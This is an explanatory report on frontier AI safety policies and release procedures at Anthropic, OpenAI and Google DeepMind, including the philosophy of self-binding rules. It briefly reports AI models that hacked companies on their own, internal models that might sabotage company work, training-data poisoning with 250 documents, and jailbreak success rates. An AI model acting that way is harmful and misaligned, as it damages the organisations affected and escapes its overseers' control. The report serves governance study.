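# Binding Release Procedures and Safety Policies inside AI Companies

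## What AI companies promise before they release a model

A frontier safety policy sets out how an AI company will test its most capable models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of these policies concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced hacking, and models that act autonomously. Companies began publishing them in 2023, although no law required them to. Because they were largely writing about models that did not exist yet, they mostly made conditional promises to have certain protections in place before a model with a certain ability goes into use.

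### From training to general release

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. In a training run, the company adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. It then trains the model further to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones. After that, the company gives more people access in stages, with sign-offs along the way that vary by company. In internal deployment, the company's own staff and systems use the model, often before any outsider does. In limited access, chosen partners or testers can use it too. General release opens it to the public or to all customers.

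Trouble can start in the training run. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe research in which as few as 250 malicious documents, slipped into the training data, let an attacker trigger unwanted behaviour later. The weights are also worth stealing as soon as they exist, because a thief who has them can undo the training that made the model refuse. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the founding proposal for policies of this kind, therefore makes strong information security a precondition for even building a model that could help with biological weapons. (METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities.)

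A model's users include the company's own employees. METR wrote that a company should not deploy a model, even internally, if it cannot stop people from getting help with weapons from it. Company practice seems to fall short of this. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine companies, still recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, its staff use a model broadly.

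Limiting access to a new model gives defenders time to prepare, but someone has to decide who counts as a defender. In 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself, to selected technology firms, banks and security companies, which tested it and strengthened their defences. The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026) reported that the restriction left European institutions with almost no access and led rival developers to race to build something as powerful.

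Once a model is generally released, anyone can try to get past its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, skilled attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If the company publishes the weights for download, anyone can modify the model where the company can't see it, and the company cannot recall it. A government can also overrule a company's decision to release a model. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards, in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national-security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute.

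Models can cause some harm without a malicious user, because they now take actions on computers by themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites press reports from that year that a Google model hacked three companies and a Meta model hacked another. It also cites METR's investigation of a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

### If a model can do this, then

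A capability evaluation tests whether a model has a particular ability, here a dangerous one. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies and later joined Anthropic, describes the ideal version in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Testers would give determined people without relevant training some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a biological weapon, and compare them with a group that has no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers approximate it, sometimes with harmless stand-ins in a laboratory and more often (as of 2024) with quick sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on the easy questions probably can't serve as an expert adviser, but doing well on them is much weaker evidence that it can.

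A capability threshold is the level of model ability at which a company has promised to act. Companies define it differently even for the same danger, such as chemical and biological weapons. In the policies in force in late 2025, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and deploy these weapons. OpenAI compared the help a novice would get from the model with the help available from 2021 tools.

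A safeguard is anything that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse, filtering out dangerous questions and answers, or protecting its weights against theft. Each kind fails sometimes, so developers use several together. When a company releases a model, it often publishes a system card. Unlike the policy, which is a standing rule, the system card covers only that release and reports the tests the company ran on the model and the safeguards it applied.

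Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the company must delay release or further development until protections Y are in place. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky gives the example of a model that can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The company may offer such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the coaching, and may keep the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If the company cannot meet these conditions, it should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. In practice, that probably means halting development when warning signs appear, while the model is still some way short of the capability threshold.

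Part of the appeal is that people can agree to the same promise even if they disagree about when AI will have the ability. Someone who thinks it is decades away expects to pay only for a few tests, and someone who thinks it will arrive next year expects the promise to provide real protection.

The condition has already come close to being met. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues report. ("Could not rule out" is a weaker finding than the "if" in the rule. The companies acted anyway, which is to their credit, but it also means that nobody had established that the threshold was behind them.)

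### How the policies spread

Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR posted its general proposal, which METR had been discussing with several parties. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms. Each level required stricter safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not provide them. OpenAI's first framework, labelled a beta, graded risks from low to critical. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. Google DeepMind's policy, published on 17 May 2024, was looser. It named critical capability levels but did not specify which safeguards each one required. If safeguards were not ready in time, Google DeepMind could either put the model on hold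 or add further "protocols".

Four days later, at the AI Seoul Summit hosted by Britain and South Korea on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen companies jointly agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. The companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models. They also promised, as Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* summarizes it, not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not mitigate. Four more companies joined later.

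The companies had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish their policies, and the deadline clearly affected when they did so. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of these policies and shows that Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA all published between 3 and 17 February 2025. Including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver, twelve companies had then published policies.

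The number of companies with frontier AI safety policies then stopped growing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies in its March 2025 edition and the same twelve in its December 2025 edition. Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026. A looser count would add IBM and Samsung, which have published related documents of narrower scope.

In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six Seoul signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still telling both companies to publish a full one, and telling DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud the same. Mistral and Zhipu had publicly promised a framework at a summit of governments and were by then well over a year past the deadline.

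### What the policies have in common

METR's comparison of the twelve policies picks out nine elements. The counts below are for December 2025.

| Element | What the company sets out | Policies with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
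| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of a model's dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold a model back because safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building the model for the same reason | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing that tries to bring out everything the model can do | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When it will test, and how often | 9 |
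| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Updating the policy | How and when it will revise the document | 12 |

The most important promises are the conditions under which a company says it will halt deployment or development. Halting development sets a company back more, because it stops work on the model while rivals continue with theirs, whereas halting deployment only delays the release of a finished model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both conditions. Naver, Amazon and xAI had only the condition for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had only the one for halting development, and Cohere had neither.

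METR recorded whether each element was present, a low bar that Google DeepMind's choice between a hold and further protocols was enough to meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) set a much higher bar, scoring the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

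The table also makes current commitments look stronger than they are. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, and by July the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided theirs as well. Meta, for example, replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as the measure for models at its high risk level.

### Why companies wrote them

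The first purpose was to push the company's own staff. Anthropic (2026) calls this an internal forcing function, because people build a safeguard in time if the launch depends on it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes the work involved. To keep users from tricking a model into giving weapons advice, engineers have to build filters into the production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff have to deal with customers whose innocent questions the filters block, and get outside firms that serve the model to run the same filters. Most of these people have other priorities, and the written policy gave them a shared one. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached its present level of protection without this policy or one very like it, though he is unsure that the result was worth all the effort. He led the rewriting of the policy, so he is not a neutral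 source, but his willingness to express that doubt makes the rest of his account more credible.

Another purpose was to try out practices that lawmakers might later adopt. Companies can write and revise a policy faster than a legislature can pass a statute, and METR hoped the experience would inform standards, audits and regulation. It also wrote that it did not intend the policies to replace regulation, then or ever. California has since adopted one such practice and now requires large developers to publish a framework (Governor of California, 2025).

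The policies were also meant to earn trust. METR wanted adoption to be a strong and reliable signal that a developer would notice when further scaling had become too dangerous, and would react. Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy its policy and that shared thresholds would lead to agreement about the risks. In 2026 it reported that rivals had copied the policy, but that agreement had mostly not followed because test results were too ambiguous to settle whether a model had crossed a threshold.

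These purposes do not all need the same kind of promise. Karnofsky argues that the embarrassment of missing a published standard is enough to push staff. A legislature can borrow a good practice from a company even if the company later abandons it. Trust requires more, because a signal about how a company will behave under pressure is useful only if the company then behaves that way, even when it would rather not.

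And every one of the twelve policies provides for its own revision. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's alone, the first from September 2023 and the latest, version 3.4, from July 2026. Zhu traced 306 changes to existing commitments across seven companies and classed 230 of them as weakening, removing or relocating the commitment. (Language models did much of the classifying and no second person checked it independently, but the majority survives if one leaves out any single company.)

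Karnofsky replies that the policies were always designed to be revised. He writes that Anthropic never gave up the right to change its policy and that a voluntary pause was not a core goal of such policies, although he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was binding itself. One critic, in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answered that nobody has committed to a pause "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Both could be correct, because Karnofsky is describing what the documents permitted and the critic is describing what counts as a commitment. If they are, what the companies published was useful but never quite a promise.

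## What makes a company's own rule binding

### Six forms of the same rule

Suppose an AI company intends to have outside experts test each new model before general release to see whether it can help with biological weapons. The company can write that intention down in at least six forms, and releasing a model untested would be a different kind of failure under each.

| Form | The release rule in that form | If the model goes out untested |
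|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "We expect that outside experts will have tested the model before we release it." | The company was mistaken |
| Goal | "We aim to have outside experts test the model before we release it." | The company fell short |
| Policy | "Our staff release a model only after outside experts have tested it." | Someone broke an internal rule, or the company changed it |
| Promise | "We promise our customers not to release the model until outside experts have tested it." | The company wronged its customers |
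| Self-binding device | "We have given the outside experts a key without which nobody can release the model." | The device failed |
| Legal duty | "A developer that releases a model before outside experts have tested it must pay a fine." | The company broke the law |

With a self-binding device, the company acts now to make a later change of course impossible or damaging to itself, rather than only stating what it will do.

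A single document can mix several forms, so a reader has to check the verb in each statement. In 2023 Anthropic undertook to forecast each model's abilities before training it, but added that the forecasts were "not hard commitments". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company writes that it "will" maintain or improve its protections against weapons misuse, "expects" to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the whole industry for that danger, and "cannot commit" to following all its industry recommendations alone.

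The 2023 policy also required Anthropic's contracts with the firms that distribute its models to include a mechanism binding those firms to the same or similar safety measures. A partner that ignored those measures could be in breach of contract, while Anthropic would only be violating its own policy, which its board could amend.

### The puzzle of self-release

Thomas Hobbes argued in Part II of *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign is not subject to the country's laws, because a sovereign can repeal any law that becomes a nuisance. He reasoned that anyone who can get free of a rule at will is already free of it, so "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". A company whose board can rewrite its safety policy seems to be in the same position.

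The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* sets out the philosopher Marcus Singer's 1959 argument that there are no duties to oneself. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A and can release A by giving up that right. But nobody can release themselves from a duty. These claims conflict if A and B are the same person. Singer concluded that a "promise to myself" only expresses determination. By that reasoning, a safety policy that a company addresses only to itself is a statement of its current intentions.

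G. A. Cohen rejected the step from "can be free" to "is free". A law that covers its own maker binds the maker until it is repealed. Rosati (2011), in *The Importance of Self-Promises*, defends promises to oneself in a similar way. If you owe a friend money, she could let you off at any time, but you still owe it until she does. Rosati thinks the real difficulty is telling whether people who fail to do what they promised themselves have broken the promise or released themselves from it.

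It is easier to tell whether a company has broken its own rule or released itself from it than to tell the same about a person, because a company leaves a written record when it changes a rule. If Anthropic's board approves a new policy and the company then launches a model that the old policy would have stopped, the company has released itself from the old rule. If it launches the model while the old policy is still in force, it has broken the rule.

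Paul Schofield objects that a duty one can cancel at will doesn't constrain anybody, so there is little point in calling it a duty. The best reply is that not every decision to cancel counts as a valid release. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two contrasting cases. In Yuliya Kanygina's case, a diabetic called Linda tells herself that a piece or two of cake can do no harm. She knows the risk and decides carelessly, so she has not released herself, and her later guilt is appropriate. In Janis Schaab's case, someone who has resolved to save up for a laptop gets a pay rise and can afford it at once, so dropping the resolution seems fine.

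A company might drop a safety test because it has learned that the test measures nothing useful, or because launch is a week away and the model is about to fail. Only the first company has learned something that justifies the change, but both will probably announce that they have, and outsiders will struggle to tell them apart.

Jorah Dannenberg offers a different defense of self-promises, describing them as an activity of the will by which people preserve and protect what they value. He argues that a sincere promise to someone else always includes a promise to oneself. If he is right, a company cannot sincerely promise the public that it will hold back a dangerous model unless it also makes that promise to itself.

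T. M. Scanlon's account of promises in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) avoids Hobbes's puzzle because it bases the obligation on what the promise does for other people. Suppose A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something unless B agrees otherwise. A knows that B wants this assurance, A intends to give it, and both of them know all this. A must then do it unless B consents to A not doing it or there is some special justification. A can no longer cancel the obligation alone, because only B can release A.

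Anthropic did give assurances to others. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement that welcomed the British government's support for such policies, it called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its own policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writes that the later rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. But the same Anthropic statement said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally", and the policy said that it would change and that updates would be published in the document before they took effect. On the most cautious reading, then, Anthropic assured people that it would either pause or first publish a different rule, which is still an assurance but a much weaker one than a promise to pause.

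Scanlon's view has a well-known difficulty. A friend who never repays loans swears that he will repay this one. You don't believe him, so he has not assured you of anything, but he still seems to owe you what he promised. If obligation depended entirely on being believed, a company could escape the promises in its safety policy by revising them so often that nobody took them seriously.

### What it is to follow a rule

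A company bound by a rule can still fail to treat it as one, by reopening the question at every launch and considering the rule alongside revenue, customers and rivals. Joseph Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) explains what is missing through the idea of an exclusionary reason. Ordinary reasons count for or against an action, while an exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of Raz's examples, Ann hears late in the evening about an investment that she must accept or refuse by midnight. She is too tired to trust her judgement, so she refuses. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own assessment of the investment, even though it has no bearing on whether the investment is good.

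A footnote in Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to relax a model's safeguards if defences against weapons improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but not to count information that rival companies' language models had made available. Under that policy, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other models did. The 2026 policy conditionally allows Anthropic to consider marginal risk, which is the risk one company's model adds given the risk that other models already pose. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, Anthropic's periodic assessment of its models' overall risk. The trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors.

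Raz argues that it can be rational to follow a rule even when that means ignoring a good reason, because people sometimes come closer to doing what they have most reason to do if they follow a rule than if they judge each case themselves. This is plausible when the people judging are tired or hurried, or want a particular answer, and a team about to launch a product is often all of these.

Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) describes a rule as an entrenched generalisation, meaning one that settles a case even when it serves its purpose badly. Suppose a restaurant puts up a "no dogs" sign so that customers can eat undisturbed. The sign keeps out a quiet old dog and lets in a man who shouts into his phone. If the manager admits every dog that seems quiet, the manager is applying the sign's purpose instead of the rule. Any such rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, and people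 accept this because the rule is predictable and they don't have to trust the judgement of whoever applies it.

Anthropic faced a small case of this in the first year of its safety policy, which required a round of tests every three months. It completed one round three days late. Anthropic reported that the extra time had produced better tests and that the lapse posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months. The delay probably served the rule's purpose, but on Schauer's account it was still a breach. Anthropic recorded it as one, which is some evidence that the company was treating the schedule as a rule. Anthropic also concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, which may be right, although more flexible rules settle fewer cases.

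### Seven questions to ask of a clause

The first thing to ask of any clause is whether its trigger and response are fixed in advance. If either is left open, the decision goes back to the judgement that the rule was meant to replace. Another question is who interprets the clause, because Hobbes warned that a crafty interpreter of a law "becomes the Legislator". A company that can bind itself may also be able to release itself, so it matters who can amend the clause and how fast. It also matters who would see a breach, because an assurance is worth little to people who could never find out that the company had broken it. Self-binding works by making a breach more harmful to the company, so one should ask how great that harm would be. The last question is who can enforce the clause, since a legal duty depends on someone outside the company being able to do so.

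Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a similar standard for accountability, taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens: others must be able to see what someone does, demand a justification and impose consequences. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and calls the voluntary commitments of frontier companies the weakest design among them. The US regulator of medical devices gets the top rating for accountability, partly because it can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. (These are one analyst's ratings, as Rost acknowledges.)

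The answers about trigger and response show how strict a clause is, and the other five answers show how much force it has. Three clauses from Anthropic's policies illustrate how widely strictness and force can differ.

Anthropic's 2023 pause rule was strict. It required the company to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computing power that also counts improvements in training methods. The threshold for a model's ability to operate and copy itself without human help was a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks. Thresholds were set below the real danger level, with a sixfold safety margin. If a model reached one before the required security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the risk. If the model had already passed the real danger level, Anthropic would immediately lock down its weights, and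 senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether to delete them.

The second clause is a goal from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets that Anthropic has had to maintain since February 2026. Most of the targets have deadlines. The 2026 policy describes them as "not hard commitments" but public goals that the company will grade itself against. One was to finish the first phase of two experimental security projects by 15 May 2026. The third clause is a pledge in the 2023 policy to publish model cards, now called system cards, for significant new models.

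| Question | Pause rule | Roadmap goal | System card pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the trigger fixed in advance? | Largely, by scheduled tests | Yes, by a date | Loosely: a "significant" new model |
| Is the response fixed? | Yes, unless Anthropic finds the test overcautious | Only a duty to report the result | Yes, but with no deadline or minimum detail |
| Who interprets? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
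| Who can amend, and how fast? | The board, after consulting the trust, with no waiting period | Anthropic, at any time | The board, on the same terms as the pause rule |
| Who would see a breach? | Mainly staff | Anyone who reads the published log | Anyone, soon after release |
| What would it cost? | Reputation, if the breach came out | Some embarrassment | Some embarrassment |
| Who can enforce? | The board | Management | The board |

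The pause rule was probably the easiest of the three to break unnoticed, even though it reads like the toughest, because training happens in private. The officer in charge of the policy had to report failures to the board and the trust, but the public would learn test results only after a model was in use, and then only "where possible". Anthropic could also decide for itself that a test had been overcautious, then write new tests, update the policy and resume training. It would have more reason to break this rule than the other two, because a pause could delay its main product for months. Anthropic pledged to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which would reduce the financial pressure to break the rule without making it any harder to do so.

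The system card pledge is so vague that a very thin card would satisfy it. But if a company releases a major model without a card, anyone can notice, and the company can't claim that one exists out of public view. Publishing a card is also easier than stopping a training run. A loosely worded pledge can therefore bind a company more in practice than a strict one, at least for the limited thing it requires.

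Ten days before the Roadmap's security projects were due, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September so it could put the same people and resources into broader security improvements. In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" both projects. It had built a prototype of a highly secure working environment and a system that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. It also disclosed that, for the first project, it had not focused on physical security to match.

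Anthropic met another of its goals early. It had given itself until January 2027 to build an internal method for breaking its own safeguards that outperformed the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. In 24 comparisons on its biological weapons filters, the automated system beat the best human entry 23 times and matched it once, and it took one or two days where the human contest took weeks or months. Anthropic did less well on a goal about keeping its models in line with the constitution that describes their intended character. It had tested its own arguments less extensively than it intended, and it retired the goal in its existing form while it considered what should replace it.

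*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic wrote that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company. This is a mild penalty, and Anthropic grades itself. The log also doesn't show how much of this work would have happened without the Roadmap. Still, the postponement and the shortfalls are public because Anthropic had set dated goals and agreed to report on them. Anthropic can hardly fail to meet one of its newer goals, which is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to.

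The answer about amendment matters most of the seven, because whoever can amend a clause can change the other six. A rule could be much harder to escape, with no change in wording, if the company had to give six months' notice before loosening it. Anthropic has no such delay. In 2023 it committed to publishing changes before they took effect, and its 2026 policy also allows it to publish them on the day they take effect. The officer who interprets the policy also approves releases under it and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it.

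## How a release decision is written down as a procedure

A release procedure lists the documents that staff must write before a model goes into use and the people who must approve them. Someone with a veto can stop a release by not signing, while someone who can only reverse a decision has to find out about it and act, often when the model is already in use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind distribute these powers differently.

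### Anthropic

Most of Anthropic's sign-off steps apply to its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, rather than to individual models. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, the company's own experts draft each report. The report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. For each danger, the experts estimate how much risk remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

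Other people then criticise the draft. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic gave this job to "separate internal reviewers", who had to look for weak methods and missing evidence. Under the current text, Anthropic must still seek this kind of criticism inside the company, but it no longer has to use separate reviewers. Under both versions, it will usually ask trusted outsiders as well. Anthropic revised its wording on feedback in April and described that round of changes as mostly clarification. The change is still substantive, because a person whose job is to find fault with a report will usually read it more critically than a colleague asked for comments.

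The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any release or development plans that depend on it can go ahead. Anthropic does not state what happens if the two disagree. After approving the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust with their decision and the internal feedback, so the board and the trust ordinarily learn of the decision after it has been made.

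The exception is that they can veto the decision when marginal risk plays a major role in it. The officer interprets the policy, and so presumably also judges whether the role was major. The officer, whose approval would otherwise be enough, therefore has some say over whether anyone else has to approve.

Outside reviewers mostly come in after the two executives have decided. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Since April 2026 the trust can also ask for a review, and the trust must approve the reviewers. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move the external review ahead of the board's.

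Anthropic does not have to wait for the next Risk Report to release a new model, but the officer still has to approve the release. If Anthropic determines that the model is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly, it must also publish an analysis of the new model. Anthropic does not have to get internal feedback on this analysis or send it to the board.

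The public may use a model for about seven months before a Risk Report discusses it. If Anthropic releases a model the day after the date that a report covers, that report comes out up to 30 days later without the model in it, and the next one can follow six months after that. It is also unclear how the veto over marginal risk works in the meantime, because the board and the trust approve the Risk Report, which does not yet cover the model. One could read the clause as requiring Anthropic to write a report early, or as having no effect until the next one is due.

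Anthropic now reports on the risks that a model used only by its staff might sabotage the company's work or automate research. If either risk is significantly higher than for every model it has already analysed, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining this. That determination may come well after staff began using the model. The February version also covered an internal model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons.

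### OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, and to changes that make its earlier safety reports outdated, such as publishing a model's weights. It also covers AI agents that only staff use, if they substantially advance what such systems can do. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, decides unclear cases.

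Staff begin with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has set a score in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report, and the group either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed it, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk is left. The group can then recommend release, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones or a narrower release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

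All of this produces only a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. OpenAI adds that its leadership can decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". This is arguably reasonable, since a group that could block a launch by stalling would never have to defend its objection. But it also lets a launch go ahead before the group has finished its work.

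The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can review decisions and demand reports. The board itself can reverse a decision. OpenAI does not require anyone to bring a launch to the committee beforehand.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy Californian and European law, also requires staff to record why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would stop holding. Later readers can then check whether those conditions came about. The document refers back to the Preparedness Framework for who decides on a deployment.

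In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the procedure to a difficult case before release. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could no longer rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds. OpenAI paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

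At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI halted only some activities and let others continue under tighter controls. One can defend this, because "cannot rule out" is not the same as "has reached", and because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. But both points leave the length of the halt to OpenAI's own judgement, which nobody outside the company was in a position to dispute.

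OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Two weeks before it confirmed Astra's level, it was still preparing the new version. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, while it strengthened its safeguards. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn that proposal into rules. If it adopts them, the first sign-off would move from the end of the process to the middle of training.

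### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets an alert threshold for each dangerous ability, low enough that a model should reach it before reaching the level that worries the company. When a model crosses the threshold, staff assess how close it is to that level and write a response plan.

Internal councils then review and approve the plan. Google DeepMind gives three examples: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It joins them with "and/or", so an outsider cannot tell which councils must approve. If the model has actually reached the dangerous level, staff also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for a particular use. The company can release the model generally only after the appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate. In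 September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

On paper, this gives the councils a veto. But their members work for the company that wants to launch, and Google DeepMind does not say how they vote or what happens if one council approves and another objects.

### The three procedures compared

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
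|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A date every three to six months; between reports, a significantly more capable model | A deployment that might reach a threshold existing safeguards reports do not address | A model reaches an alert threshold |
| Evidence required | Risk Report on tests, safeguards, remaining risk and benefits | Capabilities Report, then a Safeguards Report if the model crosses a threshold | Response plan, and a safety case if the model reaches the dangerous level |
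| Who recommends | Internal experts | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the plan |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | One or more internal councils |
| Who else can veto | Board and trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Nobody beforehand; the board can reverse | Nobody named |
| What the company publishes | Risk Report with redactions; analyses of significantly more capable models | Tests, results and reasons for major deployments | No fixed document for each release under the framework |
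| Is internal deployment covered? | If risks of sabotage or automated research significantly exceed those already analysed | For agents that substantially advance the frontier, and for any model at Critical | For large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |

The procedures also differ in what happens if a reviewer never answers. Google DeepMind must wait, because general release comes only after approval. Anthropic must wait for the officer, but for the board only if marginal risk is involved. At OpenAI, the chief executive can go ahead without the Safety Advisory Group, and the board has to step in if it wants a different result.

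A board's power to reverse a release depends on how the model was released. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the board can order its withdrawal, but can't take back help that users have already received. Once the company has published the weights, the board can't reverse the release. But OpenAI treats publishing an existing model's weights as a change that can require a new review.

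### Risk owners, oversight and audit

Older high-risk industries usually split these jobs between people who can check one another. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies that design to AI companies. Each major risk has a risk owner, a named person answerable for managing it. Board members oversee decisions that involve risk. Auditors who took no part in those decisions check whether staff followed the procedure and whether it works.

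None of the three companies' procedures names an owner for each risk. Anthropic's comes closest, but its officer is responsible for the whole policy rather than for a particular risk such as biological misuse or sabotage. At OpenAI, a group shares the work of assessing every risk, and Google DeepMind's framework assigns that work to councils.

OpenAI has the clearest board oversight on paper, with a dedicated committee and an explicit power to reverse any decision. Anthropic's board and trust receive every approved Risk Report. They also have a veto in one situation, which is a stronger power than reversal but much narrower. Google DeepMind's councils are part of management, and its framework gives the board of Alphabet, its parent company, no role in a release.

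Anthropic makes a stronger commitment to outside audits of its procedures than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewers could confirm that the right two people signed a Risk Report without assessing whether they should have signed it. OpenAI has outsiders audit its security, and has them test models and safeguards when it thinks a deployment warrants it, but it doesn't promise an outside audit of whether it followed its framework. At Google DeepMind, the AGI Safety Council periodically reviews how the company applies its framework. The council may also approve response plans, in which case it is reviewing its own decisions.

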